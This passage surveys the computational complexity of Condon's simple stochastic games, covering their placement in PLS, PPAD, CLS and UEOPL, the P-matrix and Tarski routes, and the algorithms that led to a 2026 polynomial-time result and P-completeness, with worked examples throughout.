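Condon's question has a yes-or-no answer, while the search version asks for an optimal positional strategy for each player. Every simple stochastic game has such a pair of strategies. In a stopping game, a program can check a proposed pair by solving the linear equations that the two strategies produce, then testing whether either player would do better by moving to another neighbour at some vertex. Condon's construction turns every game into a stopping game, so it is enough to consider stopping games.

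The task is therefore a total search problem, like finding a stationary equilibrium of a discounted game. Theorists classify these problems by the kind of argument that proves a solution exists. Several such arguments apply to simple stochastic games, placing them in smaller and smaller classes.

### Improving until nothing improves

PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains the problems that a program can solve by making one improvement after another until none is left. Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues state the model problem for PLS with two circuits in *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018). S maps each n-bit string to an n-bit string, and V gives each string a whole number, its potential. The strings are the vertices of a graph, which has an edge from x to S(x) if S(x) has the higher potential. The task is to find a vertex that no edge leaves. One must exist because the potential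 can't rise forever, but the path to it may be exponentially long.

One PLS-complete problem is to split a group of people into two teams, given a number for each pair that measures how much the two dislike each other. A split is a solution if moving any one person to the other team would not increase the total dislike between people on different teams.

Strategy improvement shows that simple stochastic games are in PLS. The strings are the max player's positional strategies, with one bit for each max vertex. For each strategy, linear programming finds the min player's best reply and the resulting values, whose sum is the potential. S makes an improving switch, as in the previous section, by changing the choice at one max vertex to a neighbour with a higher value, which increases the sum. In that section's main example, the single switch from w to u at vertex a raises the sum from 1/2 to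 2, and no further switch helps.

The potential has to be a whole number. In a game with n vertices, two different sums differ by at least 4⁻²ⁿ, so multiplying them by 4²ⁿ and rounding down preserves their order.

### The fixed point

The values of a simple stochastic game are the fixed point of its Bellman operator, which uses only maximums, minimums and averages. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function built from such operations, so finding the values is in PPAD.

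General-sum games with two alternating players are PPAD-complete, but nobody has proved this for the zero-sum case. In Hansen and Nie's hardness proof, a player's action can reward the opponent without reducing that player's own payoff. This is impossible in a zero-sum game, where every reward to one player is a loss to the other.

### One argument for both classes

A problem in both PPAD and PLS is unlikely to be complete for either, because one class would then contain the other. In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou observed that several problems without known fast algorithms, including simple stochastic games, are in both. They defined the class CLS (continuous local search) to capture such problems. An input to its defining problem consists of a continuous potential and a continuous function f from a region to itself. The task is to find a point where f lowers the potential by less than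 a given ε.

For a simple stochastic game, f is the Bellman operator. We can shorten the main example by substituting a = max(u, w) and b = min(u, w), which leaves two values to update:

u′ = 1/2 + min(u, w)/2

w′ = max(u, w)/2

Let the potential of a point be the larger of the changes that the update makes to u and w there. From u = w = 0, the updates lead to (1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4) and (5/8, 1/4), and the potential falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Only the fixed point (2/3, 1/3) has potential 0.

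The potential falls quickly here because each update at least halves the distance between any two points. Condon's construction gives a six-vertex game a halting chance of 2⁻⁵⁴. The contraction property then guarantees only that each update reduces the potential by that fraction, so halving the potential could take more than 10¹⁶ updates.

Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that CLS equals PPAD ∩ PLS. Simple stochastic games are therefore in CLS, because the fixed-point argument places them in PPAD and strategy improvement places them in PLS, although the two arguments have little to do with each other. The intersection looks larger than CLS because it contains a problem with no single function and potential of the kind that CLS requires. The input to this problem is an End of the Line graph and an unrelated PLS graph, and a solution to either one counts as an answer.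 The problem is in both classes because we can ignore one of the graphs, and every other problem in both classes reduces to it.

### A single line

Fearnley, Gordon and their co-authors defined End of Potential Line, a problem that directly combines the model problems of PPAD and PLS. Its input is an End of the Line graph, with circuits that compute each vertex's successor and predecessor, plus a potential that should rise along every edge. EOPL is the class of problems that reduce to it. In 2018 they could prove only that CLS contains EOPL, but *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem that EOPL equals PPAD ∩ PLS, and therefore also CLS.

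UEOPL, for "unique end of potential line", covers problems in which the graph should contain only one line. A program can't check this for an arbitrary pair of circuits, so the problem also accepts a proof that the promise is false. Any of the following counts as a solution:

- the end of a line
- an edge along which the potential doesn't rise
- the start of a second line
- two vertices with the same potential, or a vertex whose potential lies strictly between those of another vertex and its successor

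The last item proves that there is more than one line, because a single line with rising potential can't reach the same potential twice or skip the potential of one of its own vertices. It makes the problem easier than End of Potential Line, because two such vertices on different lines count as a solution even if each is exponentially far from any start or end. End of Potential Line would not accept them.

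The end of the line may be hard to find even when the line is unique and the potential rises along it. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) points out that evaluating the potential of a given vertex doesn't help to find a vertex with a given potential, so we can't use binary search.

The classes are related as follows:

UEOPL ⊆ EOPL = CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS

Nobody has proved that any of these classes contains a problem without a polynomial-time algorithm, since such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. There is some evidence that UEOPL is smaller than EOPL. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* shows that some EOPL problems need more than polynomially many lookups when the input is a random table and only lookups are counted. In the same setting, polynomially many lookups suffice for UEOPL, according to Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) in *No Polynomial-Time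 Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*. The UEOPL algorithm may need unlimited computing time between lookups, so the result doesn't give a polynomial-time algorithm.

### From the game's equations to the line

Fearnley, Gordon and their co-authors place simple stochastic games in UEOPL by replacing the continuous space of values with a grid and following a single line through it. The two-value example illustrates this.

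We let w take the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The update leaves u unchanged when u = 1/2 + min(u, w)/2, which has the solution u = (1 + w)/2, so the four fixed points are 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. Multiples of 1/6 are enough for the grid for u to contain all four. Because the grid for u depends on the grid for w in this way, the general reduction chooses the grid for the last coordinate first and works backwards. The resulting grids can be exponentially fine, but polynomially many digits are enough to write down their sizes.

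The line starts at u = w = 0 and raises u until the update leaves u unchanged. If the update would then increase w, the line moves to the next w and resets u to 0. The potential is 7 times the number of steps from 0 to w, plus the number of steps from 0 to u.

| w | u | u′ | Next move | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Raise u | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | Raise u | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Raise u | 2 |
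| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | u is settled and w′ = 1/4, so raise w and reset u | 3 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | Raise u | 7 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 7/12 | Raise u | 8 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Raise u | 9 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Raise u | 10 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | u is settled and w′ = 1/3, so stop | 11 |

The factor 7 makes one step of w outweigh a reset of u from its highest position, 6. The line ends at the fixed point.

The line must also be unique. At w = 2/3 we could raise u from 0 to 5/6 by the same rule, which would create a second line beyond the fixed point. To prevent this, each vertex records the current point together with the last settled point, which serves as a witness. A vertex with w = 2/3 must have as its witness a settled point at w = 1/3 from which the update increases w. The settled point at w = 1/3 is the fixed point, which leaves w unchanged, so the second line has no valid witness and disappears. The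 contraction property guarantees that each value of w has only one settled point, since two would give two witnesses and therefore two lines.

UEOPL also requires a circuit that finds the previous vertex, but the line overwrites its witness every time w changes. After two changes, going back would require the settled point from two columns earlier, which is no longer in the record.

A technique by Bitansky and colleagues, which Hubáček and Yogev improved, solves this by storing a few earlier vertices. We can represent the stored vertices as markers on numbered positions along the line. We may always place or remove a marker at position 1, but we may do so at a later position i only if there is a marker at position i − 1. Every move can therefore be undone. To reach position 3 with two markers, we place them at 1 and 2, remove the one at 1, and place it at 3. Three markers reach position 7,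 and k markers reach position 2ᵏ − 1, so thirty are enough for a line of a billion steps. The arrangements of markers become the vertices of a new line, where both the next and the previous vertex are easy to compute. After filling the gaps in the potential with dummy vertices, we can use it to check that each marker is where it should be.

With more coordinates, following the line means searching the whole range of the first coordinate for every step of the second, and the whole range of both for every step of the third. With ten coordinates of 100 positions each, this might take 10²⁰ steps, so placing the games in UEOPL does not provide a practical algorithm.

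### The P-matrix route

The linear complementarity problem provides another way to show that simple stochastic games are in UEOPL. Its input is a square matrix M and a list of numbers q. The task is to find two lists of nonnegative numbers, y and z, such that z = My + q and, in each position, either y or z is zero.

At each max vertex of a game, y and z measure how far the vertex's value lies above the values of its two neighbours. At each min vertex, they measure how far it lies below them. One of the two must be zero, because the value equals that of one neighbour. In the example, y₁ = a − u, z₁ = a − w, y₂ = u − b and z₂ = w − b. Substituting the equations for u and w gives

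z₁ = 1/2 + y₁/2 − y₂/2

z₂ = −1/2 + y₁/2 + 3y₂/2

Choosing which number is zero in each position is the same as choosing a strategy for each player. The table shows all four choices.

| Max player moves from a to | Min player moves from b to | Numbers set to zero | Remaining numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | y₁, y₂ | z₁ = 1/2, z₂ = −1/2 |
| u | w | y₁, z₂ | z₁ = 1/3, y₂ = 1/3 |
| w | u | z₁, y₂ | y₁ = −1, z₂ = −1 |
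| w | w | z₁, z₂ | y₁ = −1/2, y₂ = 1/2 |

A negative number means that a player would gain by switching. Only the second row has none, and it gives the optimal strategies.

The matrix in this example has rows (1/2, −1/2) and (1/2, 3/2). It is a P-matrix, which means that its determinant is positive and stays positive if we delete any rows and the matching columns. Here the determinant is 1 for the full matrix, and 1/2 or 3/2 after one row and its matching column are deleted. With a P-matrix, the complementarity problem has exactly one solution for every q. Gärtner and Rüst showed in 2005 that simple stochastic games reduce to problems of this kind.

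We can also view the four rows of the table as the corners of a square, with an arrow along each edge toward the strategy that the deciding player prefers. A game with n decisions gives an n-dimensional cube. If the matrix is a P-matrix, every face of the cube has exactly one sink, a corner where all of that face's arrows point in. The cube is a grid with two positions per coordinate, so the line construction applies to it too. This was surprising for such cubes in general, because their arrows can form cycles, so there is no obvious potential. Before the 2018 paper, nobody had placed the problem of finding the cube's sink in PPAD or PLS.

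The P-matrix problem appears to be harder than the game problem. *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (Ma, Végh and Vladu, 2026) lists no polynomial-time algorithm for it. The running time of the paper's method grows with the square root of the matrix's "handicap number". For a discounted turn-based game with n states, the handicap number is at most proportional to n/(1 − γ)², so the running time can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). That is reasonable for a discount factor of 0.99, but 1/(1 − γ) is about 10¹⁶ when the halting chance 1 − γ is 2⁻⁵⁴.

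### Monotone maps and Tarski's theorem

Both routes so far rely on the solution being unique. A third relies only on the update function being monotone, meaning that raising the value of one vertex never lowers the update of another. By Tarski's theorem, every monotone function from a finite grid to itself has a fixed point, even if it isn't a contraction.

In one dimension, such a point is easy to find by binary search. If f moves the midpoint up, it maps the upper half of the grid to itself, so that half contains a fixed point. With more dimensions, the midpoint may move up in one coordinate and down in another. For example, the game's update takes (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4), so the same argument doesn't let us discard half the range of u or of w.

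*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) showed that solving simple stochastic games reduces to finding a Tarski fixed point. To illustrate, suppose we round the updated values down to multiples of 1/6, which keeps the function monotone. The rounded updates stop at (1/2, 1/6) if they start from (0, 0) and at (2/3, 1/3) if they start from (1, 1). Rounding therefore creates a second fixed point, but both are within 1/6 of the true values. With a fine enough grid, every fixed point of the rounded function is close enough to the true values to determine them exactly.

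Etessami and colleagues also placed the Tarski problem in PPAD and PLS, and therefore in CLS. Much of the later work counts how many times an algorithm must evaluate f when it can learn about f only through evaluations. For a grid with n positions in each of d dimensions, Chen, Gao, Li, Rubinstein and Yannakakis proved in 2026 that about 5ᵈ · (log n)^⌈log d⌉ evaluations are enough. With 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the exponent of log n from 334 to 10, but the factor 5ᵈ is still exponential in d. They also proved a lower bound of roughly (log n)^(½ log d), which grows faster than any polynomial.

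That lower bound leaves open whether an algorithm could do better by using the circuit that computes f. Batziou, Hollender and their co-authors give strong evidence that no such algorithm runs in polynomial time. Their subexponential-time reduction turns a UEOPL line into a monotone function, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski fixed points would break several standard cryptographic assumptions. Since simple stochastic games do have a polynomial-time algorithm, monotonicity alone is very unlikely to explain why they are easy.

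### Shapley's concurrent games

When the players of a zero-sum game move simultaneously, the values may be irrational. Here is a game with one state and two actions for each player:

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | Player 2 pays 2, and the game stops | No payment, and the game stops |
| Player 1 picks 2 | No payment, and the game stops | Player 2 pays 1, and the game repeats with probability 1/2 |

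If v is the value of the game, the last outcome is worth 1 + v/2 to player 1. A one-shot game with payoffs x and y on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has value xy/(x + y). So v = 2(1 + v/2)/(2 + 1 + v/2), whose positive solution is 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828. Player 1's optimal probability of picking action 1 is √2 − 1.

This solution can't be written exactly as a list of fractions, so finding exact optimal strategies isn't in PPAD. Hansen and Nie report that Etessami and Yannakakis proved the problem is in FIXP, the class of exact fixed-point problems, and is at least as hard as SqrtSum. Its precise complexity is still open.

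Approximating the values to within a given ε doesn't require deciding whether a sum of square roots lies just above or just below a whole number. But the grid argument that works for simple stochastic games fails here, because no grid of fractions contains an irrational fixed point. If we accept an approximate fixed point instead, the solution is no longer unique, since infinitely many approximate solutions surround the exact one.

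*Monotone Contractions* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2024) overcame this for functions that are both monotone and contracting, by proving that finding an approximate fixed point of such a function is in UEOPL. Shapley's update is monotone because raising the value of a future state never lowers the value of the current one-shot game, and it is a contraction because the stopping probability is positive. Approximating Shapley's values is therefore also in UEOPL.

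A polynomial-time algorithm for Condon's games wouldn't automatically extend to these games, because the known equivalences between models cover only turn-based games. The quasipolynomial algorithm in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) does cover them, because it applies to any function that contracts the largest coordinate difference between two points.

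### Membership without hardness

Membership in a class means that simple stochastic games are no harder than the class's model problem, but they may be much easier. No one has shown that they are hard for PPAD, PLS, CLS or UEOPL.

The 2018 paper did prove that a related grid problem is UEOPL-complete. One coordinate of the grid holds a guess for h, the vertex halfway along a line of 2ⁿ vertices, and the potential shows whether the guess is right. If it is, the remaining coordinates search the second half of the line. If not, they search the first half and end at the vertex just before h. The successor circuit then gives h, and comparing it with the guess shows whether to move the guess up or down. Each half is split in the same way, so the grid's fixed point marks the end of the line.

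This grid problem requires unique solutions only when we fix the coordinates in one particular order, whereas a contraction has unique solutions whichever coordinates we fix. Fearnley, Gordon and their co-authors conjectured that contraction maps, P-matrix problems and finding the sink of an oriented cube are also UEOPL-complete, but they did not believe that simple stochastic games are. In the UEOPL-complete problems, the solution is guaranteed to be unique only if the input satisfies the promise, whereas every stopping game has exactly one list of values.

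Cryptography provides a stronger reason for doubt. One can repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, a large product of two secret primes. Nobody knows how to skip ahead without the primes. With suitable cryptographic proofs, a program can check that a number is the result of step i without repeating the earlier steps. The results then form a single line whose potential is the step number. If the line has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, finding its end in polynomial time would mean skipping almost all of them. Under assumptions about repeated squaring and these proofs, Ephraim and colleagues showed that UEOPL contains hard problems.

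The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't remove this evidence, because translating a UEOPL problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables, as it can for the travelling salesman problem. Batziou, Hollender and their co-authors conjecture that no algorithm can solve UEOPL problems with n-bit potentials in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0, even with an extra factor polynomial in the input length.

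If a problem with a polynomial-time algorithm is complete for a class, every problem in that class has a polynomial-time algorithm. Simple stochastic games have had one since autumn 2026. If they were UEOPL-complete, a program could therefore find the end of the squaring line in polynomial time. If they were PPAD-complete, a program could find a Nash equilibrium of any two-player one-shot game in polynomial time too.

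## Algorithms for simple stochastic games, from exponential to polynomial time

In a simple stochastic game with 100 max vertices, the max player has 2¹⁰⁰ positional strategies, about 10³⁰. Linear programming can evaluate any one of them quickly, but there are too many to evaluate them all. Until 2026, every known algorithm for these games either needed more than polynomial time in the worst case or was fast only on restricted games.

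### Value iteration and strategy improvement

Value iteration, which starts from zero and applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, converges quickly on the example with vertices a, b, u and w, but a row of average vertices can make it extremely slow. Suppose there are 30 in a row. Heads moves the token to the next vertex, or from the last one to the 1-sink, and tails sends it back to the first. The token eventually reaches the 1-sink, so every vertex in the row has value 1. But getting there from the first vertex takes 30 heads in a row, which requires about two billion tosses on average. After a million updates, the estimate for the first vertex is still below 0.0005, and each further update changes it by less than a billionth, so it seems to have converged.

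Strategy improvement always ends at an optimal strategy, but Friedmann's thesis, which Dorfman and Zwick cite, describes games on which the usual versions need exponentially many rounds. The improving switches in these games imitate a binary counter, so the max player's strategy goes through exponentially many settings before it becomes optimal.

Such cases may be rare. Loff and Skomra showed in 2024 that strategy improvement takes polynomial time on average for certain games without chance moves if we add a little random noise to the rewards. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives algorithms with this kind of guarantee for such games on any graph.

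Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*, compare these two methods with quadratic programming. Unlike a linear program, a quadratic program can represent a game with both players. For the main example, it minimises

(a − u)(a − w) + (u − b)(w − b)

under the conditions that a is at least u and w, that b is at most u and w, and that u and w satisfy their own equations. Neither product can be negative, and the sum is 0 only at the values of the game. However, the function isn't convex, so there is no guarantee that a solver reaches this point quickly.

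### Ludwig's random choice

Ludwig gave a faster algorithm in 1995, in *A subexponential randomized algorithm for the simple stochastic game problem*. It starts with any strategy of the max player. It picks a max vertex at random, fixes the strategy's current choice there, and solves the smaller game recursively. If changing the fixed choice would then help, the algorithm changes it and solves the game again from the improved strategy.

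The random pick helps because a successful switch usually settles several vertices at once. Rank the max vertices by how well the max player could do with the current choice frozen there. If the algorithm picks the vertex with the i-th lowest rank and then finds an improvement, the new strategy beats anything possible with any of the i lowest-ranked choices. The algorithm never returns to those choices, so at most d − i of the d vertices remain undecided. On average, the number of steps f(d) therefore satisfies

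f(d) = f(d − 1) + (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(d − 1))/d

With f(0) = 1, this gives f(100) ≈ 28 million, compared with 10³⁰ strategies. f(d) grows roughly like e^(2√d), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

The time bound hardly improved over the following decades. In *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues still describe a randomised subexponential algorithm as the best available and note that all known deterministic algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Their own algorithm is for games whose graphs resemble trees.

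### Games with a fixed discount factor or few random vertices

Strategy improvement is fast if the discount factor γ stays fixed. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that a turn-based game with n states and m actions needs at most about m/(1−γ) · log(n/(1−γ)) rounds. With 100 states, 200 actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 14,000 rounds. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Linear Equations*, improved the best bound by a logarithmic factor. These bounds don't help with Condon's games, because the stopping versions of those games halt with such small probability that 1/(1−γ) is exponentially large.

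Games with few random vertices are also easier. Gimbert and Horn observed that ranking the random vertices by value determines both players' best moves. The max player steers the token towards the highest-ranked random vertex they can force it to reach, and the min player steers it towards the lowest. An algorithm can try every ranking and check whether the resulting values match it.

In the main example, the random vertices are u and w. If u ranks above w, the max player moves from a to u and the min player from b to w. This gives u = 2/3 and w = 1/3, which is consistent with the order. If w ranks above u, the max player moves from a to w and the min player from b to u. This gives w = 0 and u = 1, which contradicts the order.

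Trying every ordering of k random vertices takes k! attempts. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen reduced the time for games with fair coins to about k · 2ᵏ · (k log k + n), where n is the total number of vertices. For k = 20 and n = 100, that is about four billion steps, while 20! is more than two billion billion.

In games with long-run average rewards, the size of the rewards can also affect the running time. *A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that is fast when the number of random vertices is fixed and the rewards are small. Its time bound grows in proportion to the largest reward, so a game with rewards in the billions could take a million times as long to solve as one with rewards in the thousands.

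### Quasipolynomial time in October 2026

The progress in 2026 came from treating the game as a fixed-point problem. The Bellman operator of a stopping game shrinks the largest coordinate difference between two points. Chen, Li and Yannakakis had shown how to find an approximate fixed point of such a function in d dimensions with only about d · log(1/ε) evaluations, but their method needed exponential time to choose where to evaluate the function next. Soleymani and Farina report that Feodorov and Haslebacher then reduced the total time to log(1/ε)^O(√d log d), which is subexponential in the dimension.

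On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that they solve 372 major open problems, fewer than 10% of those given to the model. One group in the *OpenAI Math Collection* contains quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. A manuscript dated October 5 covers turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games, and therefore Condon's games. On an input of L bits, its deterministic algorithm takes 2^O(log² L) steps to find the vertices whose value is at least 0. We can find the exact values by shifting all the rewards and running it again.

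2^(log² L) equals L^(log L), and the exponent log L grows slowly with the input length L. If the hidden constant were 1, an input of 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰ steps.

In the same month, Soleymani and Farina published their quasipolynomial algorithm for general contractions. It keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and repeatedly shrinks every side by one eighth, so reaching an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 520 rounds. In each round, it chooses, for every coordinate, which of two opposite faces to move inwards. Most of these choices are safe either way, and a mistake is possible only if the fixed point lies within an eighth of the side length from one of the two faces.

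To detect such cases, the algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves according to the side lengths of the current search box. It solves the problem on each half, holding the other coordinates at the centre, and combines the two answers into a single point. Evaluating the function there shows which faces the fixed point almost touches. This test works only at tiny distances, so the algorithm repeats it on many slightly shifted boxes and takes a weighted vote, a technique from machine learning called boosting. The repetitions multiply each time the dimension is halved, so the total is quasipolynomial rather than polynomial.

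Soleymani and Farina noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for this fixed-point problem would settle the complexity of Condon's games.

### The polynomial-time result

On November 24, OpenAI released two results on linear programming. One was a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the size of the input numbers. The other refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which stated that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path of at most polynomially many edges. Four days later, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) listed both results together with a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Its opening list links to manuscripts for the two linear programming results but not for the game algorithm. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!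 And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) mentions a machine-checked Lean certificate for the Hirsch refutation.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives a full proof of the central step, although its main subject is a narrower problem. It adapts the extremal prices method from OpenAI's linear programming preprint to find approximate fixed points in polynomial time.

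### Hints from a contraction

Suppose f contracts the largest coordinate difference and has the fixed point v. For any other point x, every coordinate of f(x) is closer to v than the farthest coordinate of x. That farthest coordinate therefore moves towards v, but the others may move away from it.

The two-value form of the main example illustrates this. It has the update u′ = 1/2 + min(u, w)/2 and w′ = max(u, w)/2, and the fixed point (2/3, 1/3). The update takes (0.7, 0.9) to (0.85, 0.45). It lowers w, which was far too high, but raises u, which was already slightly too high.

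Evaluating f at a point thus gives a hint for each coordinate, "raise" or "lower", but we can rely only on the hint for the coordinate farthest from its value in v. An algorithm that doesn't know v can't tell which coordinate that is.

The method describes the fixed point by two hidden demands for each coordinate, a lower bound and an upper bound, and the algorithm has to find a point that meets all of them. In the example, with an allowed error of 0.1, u must be between 0.617 and 0.717, and w must be between 0.283 and 0.383. A demand's shortfall is the amount by which a point misses it. At (0.7, 0.9), the only positive shortfall is 0.517, because w is above its upper bound. The hint is always right for the demand with the largest shortfall, unless the point already meets every demand.

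### Experts, bets and prices

The algorithm keeps a pool of experts. Each expert guesses four demands, such as "u is at least 0.6", and a threshold below which a shortfall doesn't matter. The pool contains every possible combination of guesses, so some experts guess correctly. Each expert starts with a wealth of 1.

In each round, the algorithm proposes a point, whose coordinates we can think of as prices. An expert's penalty at a given price vector is the amount by which the largest shortfall they see exceeds their threshold, or 0 if they are satisfied. The algorithm proposes the price vector that minimizes the sum of these penalties, weighted by the experts' wealth. Each dissatisfied expert then bets that the feedback will favour moving the price in the direction they want. A correct bet raises the expert's wealth by a sixteenth, and a wrong one lowers it by a sixteenth.

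Suppose there is one price, and one expert believes it should be at least 2, another at least 5, and a third at most 3. If they are equally wealthy, any price from 3 to 5 minimizes the total amount by which the price violates their beliefs. At a price of 4, the second expert bets on "raise", the third bets on "lower", and the first is satisfied. Whatever the feedback, one of the two bettors gains as much as the other loses.

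In general, the winners can never hold more wealth than the losers. If they did, moving the prices in the direction of the feedback would have reduced the total, so the proposal wouldn't have been the best one. The experts' total wealth therefore never grows.

### Where the feedback comes from

The hints at the proposal y aren't enough, because the experts bet on many coordinates and only one hint is reliable. The algorithm therefore calls itself to find a better point x and compares it with y. The feedback for a coordinate is "raise" if x is higher than y there and "lower" if x is lower. If they are equal there, the algorithm uses the hint that f gives at x.

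To see why this works, suppose that every shortfall at x is at most some threshold, and that a certain demand has a shortfall of at least this threshold at y. If x comes closer than y to meeting this demand, the comparison points in the right direction. If x and y agree on that coordinate, the demand has the largest shortfall at x, so the hint from f is correct. An expert who bets on this demand therefore wins in either case.

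Suppose that the proposals keep missing many demands. The proof samples four demands at random and considers the expert that guesses all four correctly. When at least 3/16 of the demands (by a weight that the proof assigns to each) have a large shortfall, the sample includes at least one of them with probability at least 1 − (13/16)⁴ ≈ 0.56. The experts with correct guesses therefore win more often than they lose, which three guesses per expert wouldn't guarantee. Their wealth grows by about 0.4% on average with each such proposal. Since the total wealth can't exceed the number of experts, there can be only a limited number of these proposals.

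The algorithm makes enough proposals that most of its recursive calls must return good points. It then takes the median of the returned points in each coordinate. If more than half of the points meet a demand, so does the median.

The algorithm's recursive calls can also fail, so each call receives 1/16,384 of every expert's wealth and returns it with any gains or losses. A failed call makes the correct experts richer, so these failures can't happen too often either.

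### Why the time is polynomial

The calls end at depth D, where the algorithm returns the median of the D proposals that led there. The proof starts with equal weights on the 2d demands. After every proposal, it multiplies the weight of the worst-served fifth by 4 and divides all weights by 1.6, so that they still add up to 1. If more than half of the proposals had served some demand badly, its weight would have grown to at least (√4/1.6)ᴰ/(2d) = (5/4)ᴰ/(2d). No weight can exceed 1, so this can't happen if D is large enough that (5/4)ᴰ > 2d. For 1,000 dimensions, D = 35 is enough.

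Each call above that depth makes 524,289 further calls, except the first, which makes somewhat more. Since this number is constant and there are about log d levels, the total is a power of d, about d⁶⁰. In the algorithm of Soleymani and Farina, by contrast, the number of calls per level grows with the dimension and the precision.

There are too many experts to list, because their guesses can be numbers with many digits. Lu and colleagues therefore group the experts that have behaved alike so far. Each proposal splits the groups in only a few new places, so the number of groups stays polynomial. The algorithm then finds the best prices by convex optimisation over the groups.

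If f shrinks distances by a factor of 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, the algorithm finds a point within 2^(−q) of the fixed point in time polynomial in b, q and the dimension d. Value iteration can take about 2ᵇ updates. The method also covers nonexpansive functions, which never increase distances but may not shrink them. Lu and colleagues multiply such a function by a number slightly below 1 and apply the algorithm to the resulting contraction, which gives a point that the original function barely moves.

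The constants make the method useless in practice. Even the two-value example, which we can solve by hand, would take more than 10⁴⁰ proposals.

### From fixed points to exact answers

A polynomial-time algorithm for Condon's games now takes only a few more steps. Let n be the number of vertices.

1. Add a halting chance of 2⁻⁹ⁿ to every move. The Bellman operator on the original vertices then shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 − 2⁻⁹ⁿ.
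2. Use the extremal-price method to approximate the values of the new game to within 2⁻⁶ⁿ. This takes polynomial time because b = 9n and q = 6n.
3. The halting chance lowers the values by at most 2⁻⁶ⁿ, so each approximate value is within 2 · 2⁻⁶ⁿ of the original one.
4. The original values are fractions with denominators of at most 4ⁿ, and two different fractions of this kind are at least 2⁻⁴ⁿ apart. Only one of them is close enough to each approximate value, and the continued-fraction method finds it quickly.

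The main example has four unknown values, so their denominators are at most 4⁴ = 256. If a is approximately 0.66667, with an error of at most 0.000005, then a must be 2/3.

We can then answer Condon's question by comparing the start vertex's value with 1/2. To find optimal strategies, we approximate the stopping game's values more precisely, so that we can tell any two different values apart. For a six-vertex game, this takes about 1,750 binary digits. At each vertex, the player moves to the better neighbour, or to either if they are equally good. These strategies are also optimal in the original game. The known equivalences extend the result to turn-based discounted, mean-payoff and parity games, with or without chance moves.

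| Method | Year | Time for Condon's games with n vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every strategy | – | Exponential |
| Ludwig's algorithm | 1995 | 2^O(√n), randomised |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | 2026 | 2^O(√n log² n) |
| Soleymani and Farina | October 2026 | 2^O(log³ n) |
| OpenAI's October manuscript | October 2026 | 2^O(log² n) |
| Extremal prices | November 2026 | Polynomial |

The polynomial bound for general stochastic mean-payoff games in the last row follows from a fixed-point lemma of Lu and colleagues. Their paper doesn't state the bound, and its introduction cites only OpenAI's quasipolynomial bound from October for these games. But the lemma holds for every max-norm nonexpansive function, including the Bellman operator of a game with any number of random vertices. Lu and colleagues use it only for games without random vertices, as one step towards algorithms whose number of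 operations doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

The polynomial bound isn't necessarily better at realistic input sizes. If all hidden constants were 1, L^(log L) would be smaller than L⁶⁰ for every input shorter than 2⁶⁰ (more than 10¹⁸) bits.

### P-completeness

Condon's question is now known to be in P, and it is also P-complete, meaning that every problem in P can be translated into it using memory only logarithmic in the input length. The memory limit is needed because a translation allowed polynomial time could simply solve the original problem.

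Evaluating a circuit of AND and OR gates with given inputs is a standard P-complete problem. We can turn any such circuit into a simple stochastic game. Each OR gate becomes a max vertex and each AND gate a min vertex, and each vertex has edges to its gate's two inputs. An input of 1 becomes the 1-sink, and an input of 0 the 0-sink. The max player can force a win from the output gate exactly when the circuit's output is 1. For example, "(1 or 0) and 0" becomes a min vertex with edges to a max vertex and to the 0-sink, and the min player wins by moving to the 0-sink.

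The game has no average vertices, so the problem is P-complete even without chance. Adding coin tosses doesn't move it to a higher class. P-completeness also suggests that large numbers of parallel processors can't make the worst cases dramatically faster, because otherwise they could do the same for every problem in P.

### What "as hard as simple stochastic games" now means

Before autumn 2026, researchers could argue that a problem was hard by reducing simple stochastic games to it. Such reductions are still correct, but they now show only that the problem is at least as hard as a problem in P.

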